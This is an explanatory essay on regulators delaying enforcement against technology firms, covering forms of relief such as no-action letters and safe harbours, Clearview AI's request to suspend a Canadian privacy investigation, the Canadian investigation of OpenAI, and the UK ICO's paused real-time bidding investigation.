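# Asking regulators to hold off until rules exist: what happened in privacy, finance, drones and AI

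## What firms ask for when they ask a regulator to wait

Regulatory forbearance is a decision by a regulator or legislature not to apply or enforce a legal duty for a time. Technology firms usually ask for it when a product already exists, an older law may cover it, and officials have promised specific rules or guidance but not yet written them. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI told Canadian privacy regulators that it would consider staying out of the country for two more years while they wrote guidelines on AI, and suggested that they suspend their investigation in the meantime.

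Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now work under similar conditions. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described an industry urgently warning about its own technology while the federal government had not acted. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) examined what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI want from governments and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. Until such rules exist, regulators have to decide what to do with the laws they already have.

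### Three legal situations

Requests to wait often blur the question of what the law already requires.

When no law applies, a regulator has nothing to enforce or suspend, so a firm that asks for time is asking officials not to make a rule.

In other cases a general law applies but its details are unclear. Canada's federal privacy law lets a firm use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Working out what that means for a new product takes effort, and guidance would help an honest firm.

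A firm may also ask a regulator to wait because it dislikes a clear law that already applies. Quebec requires a company to obtain people's express consent before it uses biometrics to verify their identity, and to disclose its biometric database to the province's privacy regulator. A company can do both without a guideline on AI, so if it asks the regulator to wait for one, it is asking for permission to break the law in the meantime.

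A single investigation can involve both vague and clear provisions, as the Canadian one did. A regulator may then need to split a request to wait and answer it in parts, because waiting for guidance makes sense only where the guidance could change the answer.

Agencies sometimes add to the confusion. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has at times issued no-action letters, which state that an agency or its staff do not intend to act against a described activity. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) asked applicants to explain how consumers would benefit from a product sold "without compliance with the law at issue". That wording assumes that the product would break the law, even though the CFPB would take no position in the letter itself on what the law means.

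### The forms of relief and their legal force

Firms ask for seven main kinds of relief.

| Form | Who can grant it | Does it bind the agency? | Does it stop private lawsuits or other regulators? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended investigation | The investigating regulator | Rarely; the regulator can reopen the case | No | The regulator resumes or closes the case |
| Delayed enforcement | The agency, by announcement, or the legislature, by statute | An announcement usually does not; a statute does | An announcement does not; a statute may | On the stated date, or earlier if the agency changes course |
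| No-action letter | Agency staff or the agency's head | Varies by agency | No | It expires, the agency withdraws it, or the facts change |
| Exemption | An agency with a legal power to exempt | Yes | Yes, for claims that rest on the lifted rule | It expires, the agency revokes it, or the firm breaks a condition |
| Safe harbour | The legislature, or an agency acting under a statute | Yes, while the firm meets the conditions | Yes, for claims under the statute concerned | The firm stops meeting the conditions, or the grantor withdraws it |
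| Moratorium | The legislature | Yes | It stops the authorities that the statute names; private suits depend on the wording | On its sunset date (the date it lapses unless renewed), or on repeal |
| Deference to another authority | The regulator or the legislature | Only if a statute or formal rule requires it | No, unless a statute provides for it | The other authority's regime lapses, or the grantor withdraws |

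When an agency announces that it will delay enforcing a law, the law still takes effect and breaking it is still unlawful, but the agency does not act on breaches until a later date. Many firms suppose that such a delay changes more than this. The Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* (2014) gives the example of minimum coverage requirements for American health plans, which became law in January 2014. The responsible agency announced that it would not enforce them against certain plans for at least a year.

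Outsiders who object to such a delay can seldom get a court to end it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners challenged the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The US Supreme Court ruled against them and held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. It recognised that Congress can override this presumption with a statute that sets out when the agency must act, though the words "shall enforce" alone are generally not enough. It also suggested, without deciding, that courts might review a policy so extreme that the agency had abdicated its duties. Lower courts have had few chances to decide what counts as abdication. The Congressional Research Service points out that a court that declines to hear such a case has not approved the delay.

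Courts can do more when an agency is late with the rules themselves. If Congress set a deadline, a judge can order the agency to finish, after weighing factors such as its other priorities and any danger to health. Congress can also remove much of what a firm might gain from prolonged drafting by writing a "hammer" provision into the statute. For example, the provision can make the agency's draft rule take effect automatically if no final rule is ready in time.

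No-action letters have their longest tradition in American financial regulation, and their force varies considerably. A favourable letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) means that its staff would not recommend enforcement on the facts the firm described. Staff may later change their minds, according to the SEC's *No Action Letters*, and the SEC's *Staff Guidance* (2024) describes staff interpretations as not legally binding. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives, defines the force of its letters in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*. A no-action letter binds only the division that issued it, so the Commission can still sue. An exemptive letter binds the whole Commission, but staff can issue one only where the Commission has a power to exempt and has delegated it to them. Barring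 extraordinary circumstances, staff will not issue any letter for conduct that came before the request, so the procedure suits firms that ask before they launch.

The promise can change considerably within one agency, as the CFPB's no-action letters show. Under its 2016 policy, agency staff would state that they had "no present intention" to act. The ABA Banking Journal, published by the bankers' trade association, called the policy "unavailing" in the headline of *CFPB Finalizes Unavailing ‘No-Action’ Letter Policy* (2016). A 2019 version committed the agency itself, rather than just its staff. The agency rescinded that policy in 2022 and issued a new one in January 2025, which limited each letter to two years and rescinded it automatically if the firm materially changed its product. The CFPB said that even this version "cannot bind" state authorities or private plaintiffs. The policy appeared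 days before a change of administration, and the law firm Husch Blackwell warned clients in *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025) that new leadership could undo it.

In Europe, a no-action letter can be advice to national authorities rather than an assurance to a single firm. The European Banking Authority's *EBA publishes No Action letter* (2025) concerns crypto firms that would need authorisation under two EU laws for the same activity. The EBA advises national authorities to wait until after 2 March 2026 to enforce one of the laws, and then to enforce it against only some of these firms. It also urges the EU's legislators to remove the overlap.

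A safe harbour protects a firm more firmly than a no-action letter because it rests on a statute and gives the firm a defence in court. Under the CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), the agency could declare that a product complied with a particular law. Three federal statutes, on lending disclosures, credit discrimination and electronic transfers, then protect the firm from liability when it acts in good faith and in line with the approval. The protection covers only those statutes, and the policy repeats the warning that an approval cannot bind states or private plaintiffs, so judges may have to decide exactly how far it reaches.

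Moratoriums and deference both shift the decision to another body. A national legislature can impose a moratorium on state or local rules, which no federal agency can do by letter. A regulator that defers accepts compliance with another authority's rules or agreements as enough, but that authority may be worried about a different harm or may never finish its rules.

### The case for waiting

Firms' most respectable argument is fair notice. People should be able to find out what the law requires before anyone punishes them, and when a general law has two plausible readings, penalizing a firm for choosing the wrong one looks like punishing it for bad luck. Firms often complain of "regulation by enforcement", meaning that an agency makes policy by suing companies one at a time when it could have published a rule. Everyone can comment on a draft rule and faces the same duty from a known date,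 whereas a settlement binds one company and leaves its rivals to guess how far the reasoning extends. Some regulators share this worry. In *Directive of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert on the Use of Staff Letters*, Tarbert told the staff of the derivatives regulator to consider whether a rule would be more appropriate than a letter.

The complaint is much weaker where the law is already clear. Suspending an investigation can also prolong the uncertainty that firms complain about, because it produces no published decision that would show other companies how the regulator interprets the law.

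Another reason to wait is that a rule drafted before anyone has used a product may forbid harmless features and miss dangerous ones, and amending it can take years. Letting people use the product first produces evidence for a better rule, but someone has to collect it. The CFPB's 2025 policy required a firm with a letter to report material signs that its product was not performing as expected, including any risk to consumers that had materialised. Without such a duty, a regulator may know little more at the end of a pause than it did at the start.

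### The case against

While a regulator waits, any harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the agreement to wait. They may keep the right to sue, but that right can be of little use. A borrower rejected by a faulty model, for example, may never learn why.

Waiting is also unfair to firms that complied. A company that kept a product off the market because its lawyers thought it unlawful loses ground to a rival that launched first and asked afterwards. The CFPB came to think its earlier letters gave recipients an unfair advantage. Under its 2025 policy, it would not approve a letter for one firm alone, would invite the applicant's competitors to apply, and would bar recipients from advertising the letter. In 2017 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had urged agencies to consider setting standards for waivers and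 exemptions and to seek public comment on them. *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (Nielson 2018) is based on a study of the subject that ACUS commissioned. Such safeguards limit favouritism among applicants but do little for a firm that obeyed the law and never applied.

The last objection is entrenchment, in which a tolerated practice becomes too disruptive or too well defended to change. Customers come to rely on the product, investors factor it into their valuations, and a regulator who acts in the fifth year faces far more opposition than one who acts in the first.

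### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology, which are seldom possible at the same time. In the early stages, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify it. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, note that later writers often cite this passage but seldom engage with the rest of his argument.

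His example was the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become very hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this rigidity to technologies coming to rely on one another, so that altering one means altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life. Those same steps make the technology harder to change, so a regulator who waits to learn its effects also lets it become entrenched.

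Firms that ask for time tend to rely on the early half of the dilemma, when officials know too little to regulate well. The later half, when the technology is entrenched and hard to change, counts against them. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo its effects, both at little expense. Genus and Stirling also find other strategies in his work, including keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment directly. This advice favours a regulatory pause that is small, closely watched and easy to end.

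Croy doubts that the advice is usable as it stands, because keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without being able to predict the technology's effects. He thinks that with most technologies, people are somewhere between knowing nothing about the effects and learning about them too late. For example, people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a car in 1908. His point is useful against exaggerated claims of ignorance. When a new product appears in an old trade such as lending, there are already decades of evidence about how lending goes wrong.

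### Five questions for every case

None of these arguments settles whether a given pause was wise. That depends on its terms and on what people did with the time, which five questions can bring out:

1. What did the firm ask for, and what did it offer in return? Or did the regulator choose to wait without a request?
2. Did the pause have an end date, and did the regulator keep to it?
3. What conditions applied, such as reporting, limits on scale, or protection for the people affected?
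4. What happened to the practice meanwhile: did it stop, change, or grow?
5. Did rules follow, and how good were they?

A rule is good here if a firm can tell from it what to do, it addresses the harm that first caused concern, and someone enforces it. A pause accelerated good rules if such a rule arrived sooner than it otherwise would have, or if it arrived on time and was better because of what officials learned while they waited. The rule should also bind the firm that received the pause on the same terms as its competitors.

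A pause entrenched a practice if the practice spread while enforcement was on hold and its size then became a reason to leave it alone or to write rules that accommodated it. Growth alone is not enough, since regulators can still impose a demanding rule on a product that has become popular. Some pauses will neither entrench a practice nor lead quickly to a rule, and a few may do both, if the rule mainly ratifies what firms were already doing.

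Judging whether a pause led a regulator to make rules sooner than it otherwise would have always involves some guesswork, because nobody can observe the rules that would have followed a refusal. The best clues are the regulator's timetable before the request and whether it cited evidence from the pause in its reasons for the final rule.

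## Canada: Clearview AI's request to suspend a privacy investigation

Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition software, mainly to police forces. The software searches public web pages, including social media, for photographs of faces and copies each one along with the page's title and address. It then converts each face into a vector, a set of 512 numbers that describes the face's features. When a customer uploads a photograph of a stranger, the software compares that face's vector with the others and returns the matching photographs, with links to the pages they came from. By early 2021 Clearview had collected more than three billion images without asking any of the people in them for consent.

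In February 2020, after press reports about Clearview AI, the federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta opened a joint investigation. Their findings appear in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). Police forces and other organisations across Canada had opened 48 Clearview accounts and run thousands of searches, though only the national police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), became a paying customer. Clearview cut off every Canadian user except the RCMP in March 2020 and withdrew from the country in July.

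### What Clearview offered

On 29 October 2020 the four offices sent Clearview preliminary findings against it. They said they might order or recommend that it stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting images of people there, and delete the ones it had. Clearview disputed the findings and argued, for the first time, that Canadian privacy law did not apply to it.

As an alternative, Clearview was "prepared to consider" staying out of Canada for two more years so that the commissioners could write "detailed and meaningful guidelines" on how Canadian law would deal with AI. It suggested that they suspend their investigation and issue no report or final decision. In the meantime, Clearview would try, "on a best efforts and without prejudice basis", to collect and share fewer of the images it could recognise as Canadian.

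This wording committed Clearview to very little. Clearview said it was prepared to consider taking steps, but did not promise to take them. "Without prejudice" meant that nobody could treat those steps as an admission that the law required them. The limit on collection applied only to images that Clearview could identify as Canadian, and the company kept no record of which country an image came from. It also did not offer to delete any images, so its database would still have held what the commissioners considered almost certainly millions of images of people in Canada.

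In exchange, Clearview would have avoided a published finding by four regulators that its product was unlawful, which foreign regulators, courts and customers could have read. It could have kept scraping and returned in late 2022 with a larger database, when the commissioners would have had to restart their investigation with old evidence. Clearview would have had to stay out of Canada for two more years. This was some sacrifice, since it had publicly called Canada part of its core market, but a small one, because it had already left and had only one paying customer there.

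Agreeing might also have spared the commissioners years of litigation and kept the service away from Canadian police without their having to win a case. That could be tempting for an office with a small staff. The people in the photographs would have gained much less, because police in other countries could still have searched their faces. A false match can lead police to investigate or detain the wrong person. The commissioners cited US National Institute of Standards and Technology research that found false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones.

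The proposal had an end date but no provision for a delay in the guidelines, and Clearview did not promise to follow them once they existed.

### Why the commissioners refused

The four offices published their report on 2 February 2021, about ten weeks after Clearview's written reply. They thought it was important to the public interest to finish the investigation and publish the results, especially so that other organisations planning something similar could learn from their conclusions. They also noted that Clearview had not committed to following their recommendations.

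Clearview was in effect asking the commissioners to withhold a reasoned decision about a real product for the sake of clearer guidance. Such a decision is itself a form of guidance, so the request weakens any argument based on fair notice.

New guidelines also probably would not have changed the result. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices had already issued guidelines on consent, under which a company must generally get express consent if information is sensitive or people would not expect the use. In a case about the shopping-centre operator Cadillac Fairview, the same three offices had found that creating a numerical representation of a face counts as a separate collection of personal information. All four offices concluded that Clearview's purpose, which they described as mass identification and surveillance by a private company, was inappropriate even if people consented.

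Clearview had a better case when it argued that the information it used was "publicly available." Canadian privacy laws let companies use some such information without consent, and the regulations list sources such as magazines, books and newspapers. Clearview argued that a public social media page is a publication too. The commissioners disagreed because such pages change constantly, their users keep some control over what appears on them, and a broad reading would exempt practically everything on the open internet. Reasonable lawyers could differ about this, but a guideline would only have restated the commissioners' view. Only a court could settle the question, and Clearview could hardly have brought a challenge if the commissioners had agreed to suspend the investigation and made no decision.

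### Five years of litigation

After the report, Clearview confirmed that it no longer served Canadian clients. It called the other recommendations unjustified and said it could not comply with them in any case. The federal commissioner can only recommend changes, but the three provincial commissioners can issue orders, and they did so.

The Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026) sets out the order that the province's commissioner made in December 2021. The order prohibited Clearview from offering the service to clients in British Columbia and required it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting facial data from people there without their consent, and to delete what it had. Clearview had used the same phrase in its offer a year earlier, but the order was binding, had no end date and included deletion.

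Before making the order, the commissioner asked about an Illinois lawsuit in which Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting the facial data of the state's residents and to block searches of the data it already held on them. Clearview replied that it could not do anything similar for British Columbia, but did not say why. If that was true, it could have done very little to carry out its 2020 offer to try to limit the collection of Canadians' images; otherwise, it could have done more than it offered.

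In May 2022, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy authorities published guidance on facial recognition for police agencies. This was within the two years that Clearview had proposed, but the guidance covered police forces rather than the companies that sell to them. In December 2023, about a year after the proposed suspension would have ended, the same authorities adopted principles for generative AI, a different kind of product that produces text or images. If the commissioners had accepted Clearview's offer, the suspension would probably have ended without the guidelines that were supposed to justify it.

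The Supreme Court of British Columbia dismissed Clearview's challenge in December 2024, and three appeal judges unanimously dismissed its appeal on 18 February 2026. Clearview had argued that a province cannot keep regulating a company that no longer does business there. The judges held that a regulator can base orders about future conduct on what a company did before it left. They also held that Clearview was still collecting facial data from people in the province, which was enough of a connection for the law to apply. On that reasoning, Clearview's main offer in 2020, to stay out of the Canadian market, would not have brought it into compliance. The judges also found it reasonable for the commissioner to conclude that the images were not "publicly available" in the legal sense.

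Clearview did better on that last point in Alberta. In May 2025, the province's Court of King's Bench agreed that Alberta's law applied to the company, but held that the law's exception for publicly available information was so narrow that the law also restricted ordinary search engines, which violated freedom of expression. The judge reasoned that people who post images without using privacy settings expect search engines to find them. He still upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview lacked a reasonable purpose, so the ruling did little for Clearview but could help other companies that collect data from the web a great deal. Lifshitz, in *Clearview AI v. Alberta*, counts the ruling among the year's noteworthy privacy decisions.

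The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*, which compared the cases after the British Columbia appeal, reported that the Quebec court had partly granted Clearview's request to keep material confidential but had not ruled on the merits. Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada on 20 April 2026 for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) listed the company's last written argument on 1 June. As of early June, the court had not decided whether to hear the case.

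The commissioners' refusal did not stop the scraping. In 2023 an Australian tribunal noted that Clearview had acquired 30 billion facial images, about ten times as many as when the Canadian commissioners reported, and the appeal judges in British Columbia found that it had continued to add people from the province. But the commissioners lost almost nothing by turning the offer down. Clearview told them after the report that it was no longer serving Canadian clients, and the appeal judges treated it as having done no business in British Columbia since July 2020, so it stayed out of the province's market for longer than it had offered to.

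### The same regulators and ChatGPT

The commissioners had hoped that other companies would learn from the Clearview findings. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose models it had trained mostly on text from public websites. After a complaint to the federal commissioner in April 2023, the same four offices opened a joint investigation of OpenAI in May 2023 and released their report on 6 May 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) mentions no request by OpenAI to suspend the investigation or wait for new rules.

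OpenAI instead asked for a lenient reading of existing law. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI argued that privacy statutes may not suit technologies in which a company has no direct relationship with the people whose data it uses. It urged the investigating offices to apply the statutes with flexibility and common sense. The offices agreed to be flexible but replied that the laws were technology-neutral and that only legislatures could change them.

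The Clearview findings gave OpenAI less guidance than the commissioners might have wished. OpenAI told them it knew of no Canadian case in which they had ruled against a company for processing publicly accessible information without also finding its purpose inappropriate. They had condemned Clearview's purpose, so a company with a better purpose could assume it was safe. The commissioners pointed to an earlier federal case, about the website RateMDs, to show that a company with a legitimate aim can still break the law. OpenAI also cited the Alberta ruling in Clearview's case in its defence. A decision about one company helps others, but they can argue that their facts are different, and OpenAI's facts did differ from Clearview's.

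The offices accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected excessive data to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI had removed only a few kinds of website from the training data and kept social media and discussion forums, so the data necessarily included medical details, political opinions and information about children. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices also found that OpenAI lacked valid consent, since people who posted on a forum years earlier could not have expected anyone to train a chatbot on their words.

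OpenAI had also not tested how accurately its models answered questions about individuals, and it made it too hard for people to see, correct or delete information about themselves. It had released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal data. OpenAI refused to let the investigators examine its systems, so they relied on its written answers, interviews with employees and their own tests of ChatGPT.

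By the end of the investigation, OpenAI had made substantial changes. It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. For its newer models, it built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training. In OpenAI's own tests on a public benchmark, after some tuning on similar examples, the filter caught 98–99% of the personal information and wrongly flagged 3–6% of the text it checked. OpenAI also adopted formal retention policies and added web search so users could check some answers against their sources. It promised further steps within three or six months of the report, such as warning people without an account that it might train on their chats. It also agreed to send the offices quarterly reports until it had finished.

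It is hard to say how much of this the investigation caused. OpenAI replaces its models regularly, so it would probably have retired these two anyway. The filter and the dated promises address the commissioners' concerns more directly than the retirements do. The offices treated the filter as proof that OpenAI could have trained the older models less intrusively at a comparable cost. That inference is weak, since a tool that works several years later may not have been feasible when those models were trained.

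### Four offices, different conclusions

The federal office found the complaint well-founded but "conditionally resolved", which meant OpenAI's changes would be enough if it kept its promises. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had broken their consent rules and that the problem remained unresolved. Quebec considered purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, but not consent or data retention.

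The federal and provincial offices disagreed mainly about consent. Federal law allows for implied consent, and the federal office thought that OpenAI could rely on it for future models if it greatly reduced the risk to privacy. One reason was that people had become more likely to expect companies to train models on web pages. Hardly anyone knew about this practice when OpenAI trained its early models, but by 2026 many more people had used a chatbot or at least heard how developers train them. The statutes in British Columbia and Alberta are more specific. Without express consent, a company must show, for example, that people voluntarily gave it their information for that purpose, or that it notified them and gave them a chance to refuse. The two provincial offices held that changing expectations could not satisfy those conditions.

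The federal reasoning comes close to entrenchment, even though nobody had agreed to a pause. OpenAI's practice was unlawful partly because it was unfamiliar, and it became familiar while the commissioners investigated. The federal office gave a lot of weight to the filter as well as to popularity. Still, a company that expects an investigation to take years could conclude that growing quickly will improve its legal position.

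The delay also made the findings less current. The Clearview investigation took a year, and the one into OpenAI took three. By the time the commissioners published their conclusions about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 had been out of service for almost two years and GPT-4 for about a year. The commissioners considered the safeguards on newer models but did not assess the models themselves.

A suspension would not have fixed this, because the models would have aged just as quickly and the offices would have ended up with fewer findings. Publishing conclusions in stages might have helped, for instance by ruling on the collection of training data first and on accuracy and retention later. The commissioners were also able to write guidance while investigating, although Clearview had implied that they had to choose. They adopted their generative AI principles seven months into the investigation.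 Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, made a similar point about legislation in a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, saying that current privacy laws already apply to AI but that updated ones would help.

Canadian privacy regulators have only partly settled whether companies may train models on scraped text. The federal office has described conditions under which it would accept the practice. The British Columbia and Alberta offices declined to decide whether OpenAI's newer models meet their consent rules and referred the company to the wording of the statutes.

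## Britain: the paused investigation of online advertising auctions

Canada's commissioners refused to suspend their investigation of Clearview AI, but in May 2020 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suspended its investigation of real-time bidding, an automated auction of advertising space that takes place while a web page loads. The ICO had already concluded that the whole industry was breaking the law.

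### How an auction works

The ICO's *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019) describes how these auctions work. When someone opens a page, the publisher collects information about the visitor and their device, mostly with cookies, which are small files stored on the device. The publisher's software puts this information into a message called a bid request and sends it to an advertising exchange, which passes it to many potential buyers. The buyers' software checks whether the visitor matches the audience an advertiser wants, sometimes after adding data from other sources, and decides whether to bid. The highest bidder's advert then appears on the page. Google says this all takes 100 milliseconds.

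Most bid requests include the visitor's location, device type and internet address, along with identifiers that let companies add to a profile of that person. They may also contain categories, and in 2019 the industry's standard lists of these included mental health, sexual health, substance abuse and politics. Some companies told the ICO that the categories only described the page, so that brands could avoid unsuitable sites. The ICO found published documents showing that companies also used them to target people, and said that a category attached to an identifier can reveal something about the person even if it only describes the page.

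Every company that receives a bid request gets the data, although only one wins the auction. Contracts specified how the losers should treat the data, but publishers had no technical way to make them comply. A single visit could expose someone's data to hundreds of organisations. When Harris Interactive surveyed 2,300 people for the ICO, 63% found it acceptable for adverts to fund free content, but only 36% did after reading how real-time bidding works.

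Two British laws require consent in online advertising auctions. Under regulation 6 of the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), a company needs consent to store information on someone's device or read it from there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. Advertising cookies do not qualify for this exception. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what companies then do with personal data, and in online advertising it requires explicit consent for sensitive details such as health or political opinions. Instead of getting consent, many companies relied on "legitimate interests", a GDPR ground for using data without consent when a company's reasons outweigh the effect on the person. The ICO considered that this ground could not replace consent for cookies or cover the main bid request.

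The industry therefore had little basis for an argument about fair notice. The ICO told companies that its existing guidance already applied to them.

### Six months to reform

In September 2018 Jim Killock, head of the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, and Michael Veale, a lecturer at University College London, complained to the ICO about the auction systems of Google and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body that writes technical standards. They asked the ICO to investigate the whole industry. It launched a review in February 2019, according to its *Our work on adtech*, and published its report that June.

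In its report, the ICO concluded that companies were processing sensitive data unlawfully because they did not collect explicit consent, and that many were also collecting ordinary data unlawfully. It did not expect the problems to go away without intervention, but it gave companies time to adjust and said it might review the industry again in six months. It wanted to move carefully because the market was complex, some reforms were already under way, and many small publishers were financially fragile. The report was not a formal decision and contained no orders.

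When the complainants pressed for more, the ICO replied in July 2019 that it "must not rush towards actions" that would leave the systemic problems in place, according to the Upper Tribunal's decision in *James Killock and Michael Veale v ICO* (2021). This is the best argument for its approach, since penalizing one company out of thousands might only send the same data through another. But some companies had more influence than others. Open Rights Group argued in *Our Adtech challenge* that regulators should target the bodies that coordinate the system, two of which the complaint had named.

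When the six months ended, the ICO still thought some of the industry's practices were unlawful, as Baker McKenzie's *ICO publishes adtech update* reported. In *Adtech* (2020), Simon McDougall, the ICO's executive director for technology and innovation, listed what the industry had offered. IAB UK, the bureau's British arm, had agreed to a set of principles and was writing guidance on security, on limiting the data companies collect and on how long they keep it. Google would remove content categories and improve its audits of the companies it dealt with. It had also proposed to phase out third-party cookies in its Chrome browser within two years. These cookies let outside companies follow people between websites. Other trade bodies promised guidance for their members.

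McDougall thought these measures would bring real improvements if companies fully carried them out, but none of the measures committed a company to stop using sensitive data without explicit consent. Google also missed its target date for ending third-party cookies in Chrome. Six months after that date, in July 2022, the ICO's strategic plan still listed the end of these cookies among the changes the ICO hoped to influence. McDougall wrote that engagement alone would not be enough, and warned companies that had ignored the ICO to expect it to use its wider powers.

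### The pause

Less than four months later, on 7 May 2020, the ICO paused the investigation. In a statement reproduced in the News Media Association's *ICO Pauses Adtech Investigation* (2020), it said it was reassessing its priorities and resources during the pandemic and did not want to put "undue pressure on any industry". The ICO said it was still concerned and hoped to restart within months.

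The ICO appears to have decided on the pause alone. Neither its statement nor IAB UK's (2021) account of the pause mentions a request from the industry. In California, by contrast, advertising groups openly asked the state to delay enforcing a new privacy law. The pause also fitted the ICO's plan, reported in Decision Marketing's *‘Chicken’ ICO kicks adtech investigation into long grass*, to open fewer investigations and lower fines for all firms during the outbreak. The industry had more influence over the earlier delay, because its commitments gave the ICO a reason to keep negotiating.

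A shortage of staff is a good reason to slow an investigation, but wanting to spare an industry pressure is a weaker one when the delay harms the public. Open Rights Group pointed out that people were spending more time on their devices during the pandemic, so the auctions were probably handling more of their data.

The ICO set no end date or conditions for the pause. When the complainants, Killock and Veale, asked how long it would last, the ICO answered that the law did not require it to say. In August 2020 it closed their complaint and told them the outcome was that the complaint had "assisted and informed" its broader approach. The ICO still intended to resume the investigation, but they no longer had a right to progress reports.

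The ICO resumed its investigation on 22 January 2021. McDougall said that the auctions could use sensitive data and needed people's explicit consent, "which is not happening right now", according to WiredGov's *Adtech investigation resumes* (2021). He announced audits and promised to publish the ICO's final findings. IT Pro's *ICO restarts AdTech probe following threats of legal action* linked the restart to pressure from campaigners, who had gone to a tribunal three months earlier. The pressure may have hastened the restart, although the ICO had said all along that it would resume.

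During the eight-month pause, IAB UK published guidance on cookies, sensitive data and risk assessments, and it said the restart did not change its plans. Its members therefore had better instructions than before, but according to the ICO the central breach continued.

### The complainants' challenge

Killock and Veale asked the tribunal to order the ICO to take further steps on their complaint. The ICO responded that they had never made a proper complaint, because they wanted an investigation of a whole sector and sought no remedy for themselves. It also argued that an expert regulator must be free to decide how to investigate, since only it knows its priorities, other cases and the limits of its resources.

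In November 2021 the Upper Tribunal rejected the ICO's argument that the complaint was not genuine, because the two men were worried about their own data as well as everyone else's. But the tribunal refused to make an order. Parliament had given it power only over procedural failures, such as ignoring a complaint or failing to report progress, and not over the quality of the outcome. It held that closing the complaint while continuing the wider investigation counted as an outcome, and that anyone who thought this inadequate or unlawful should have sought judicial review in the High Court.

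Open Rights Group did not appeal. It welcomed the tribunal's ruling that judges, not the ICO, decide whether the ICO has taken appropriate steps in response to a complaint. But it objected that a company can contest the substance of an ICO decision in the tribunal, which is cheaper than the High Court, while a complainant cannot. British complainants face an obstacle similar to the one that *Heckler v. Chaney* created for Americans, because it is harder to challenge a regulator for waiting than to appeal against its action.

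By then, according to Open Rights Group, Belgium's data protection authority had drafted a decision that the IAB's European consent framework, which underlies many cookie banners, was illegal. The authority was acting on a parallel complaint about the same complex market.

### What the audits produced

In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the ICO (2023) disclosed that by July 2023, two and a half years after the restart, it had taken two enforcement actions over advertising technology. Both were reprimands, which are formal criticisms without a fine. One concerned the use of real-time bidding by the government's communications service. The other went to the dating app Grindr for poor practices in sharing sensitive data with companies that appeared to be advertising firms or data brokers. Neither was aimed at a company that runs the auctions. The count understates the ICO's activity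 because it leaves out compulsory demands for information and audits.

In a second reply a week later, the ICO (2023) said that its staff had manually checked 34 of the most visited websites in Britain in spring 2021. All but one placed cookies before the visitor consented, though some of those cookies may have been essential to the site. Most organisations did not offer a "reject all" button on the first banner. The ICO wrote to the organisations where it saw possible problems, and most answered that they were essentially compliant. Only six, or 17%, confirmed that they had made changes because of the letter.

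The ICO issued no formal findings from these checks. In an internal briefing in March 2022, it acknowledged that the checks had not produced enough evidence to contradict the companies, and that getting enough would take a more rigorous sweep, more audits or full investigations. Four audits were still open in July 2023.

The ICO later cited its 2019 report when it reprimanded the gambling company Sky Betting. Slaughter and May's *The ICO's cookie focus is extending to ad tech* noted that the ICO had by then audited several data management platforms, which compile the profiles advertisers use for targeting, and had begun investigating some of them.

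### From non-enforcement to a new exception

In January 2025 the ICO promised the government, which was looking for ways to increase economic growth, to review the consent requirement in PECR. That July it asked for views on a list of low-risk advertising activities that companies could carry out without consent and with little fear of enforcement, an idea similar to a no-action letter for an entire industry. IAB UK (2025) gave two examples of these activities: contextual advertising, which matches adverts to the page instead of the person, and privacy-preserving ways of measuring how adverts perform.

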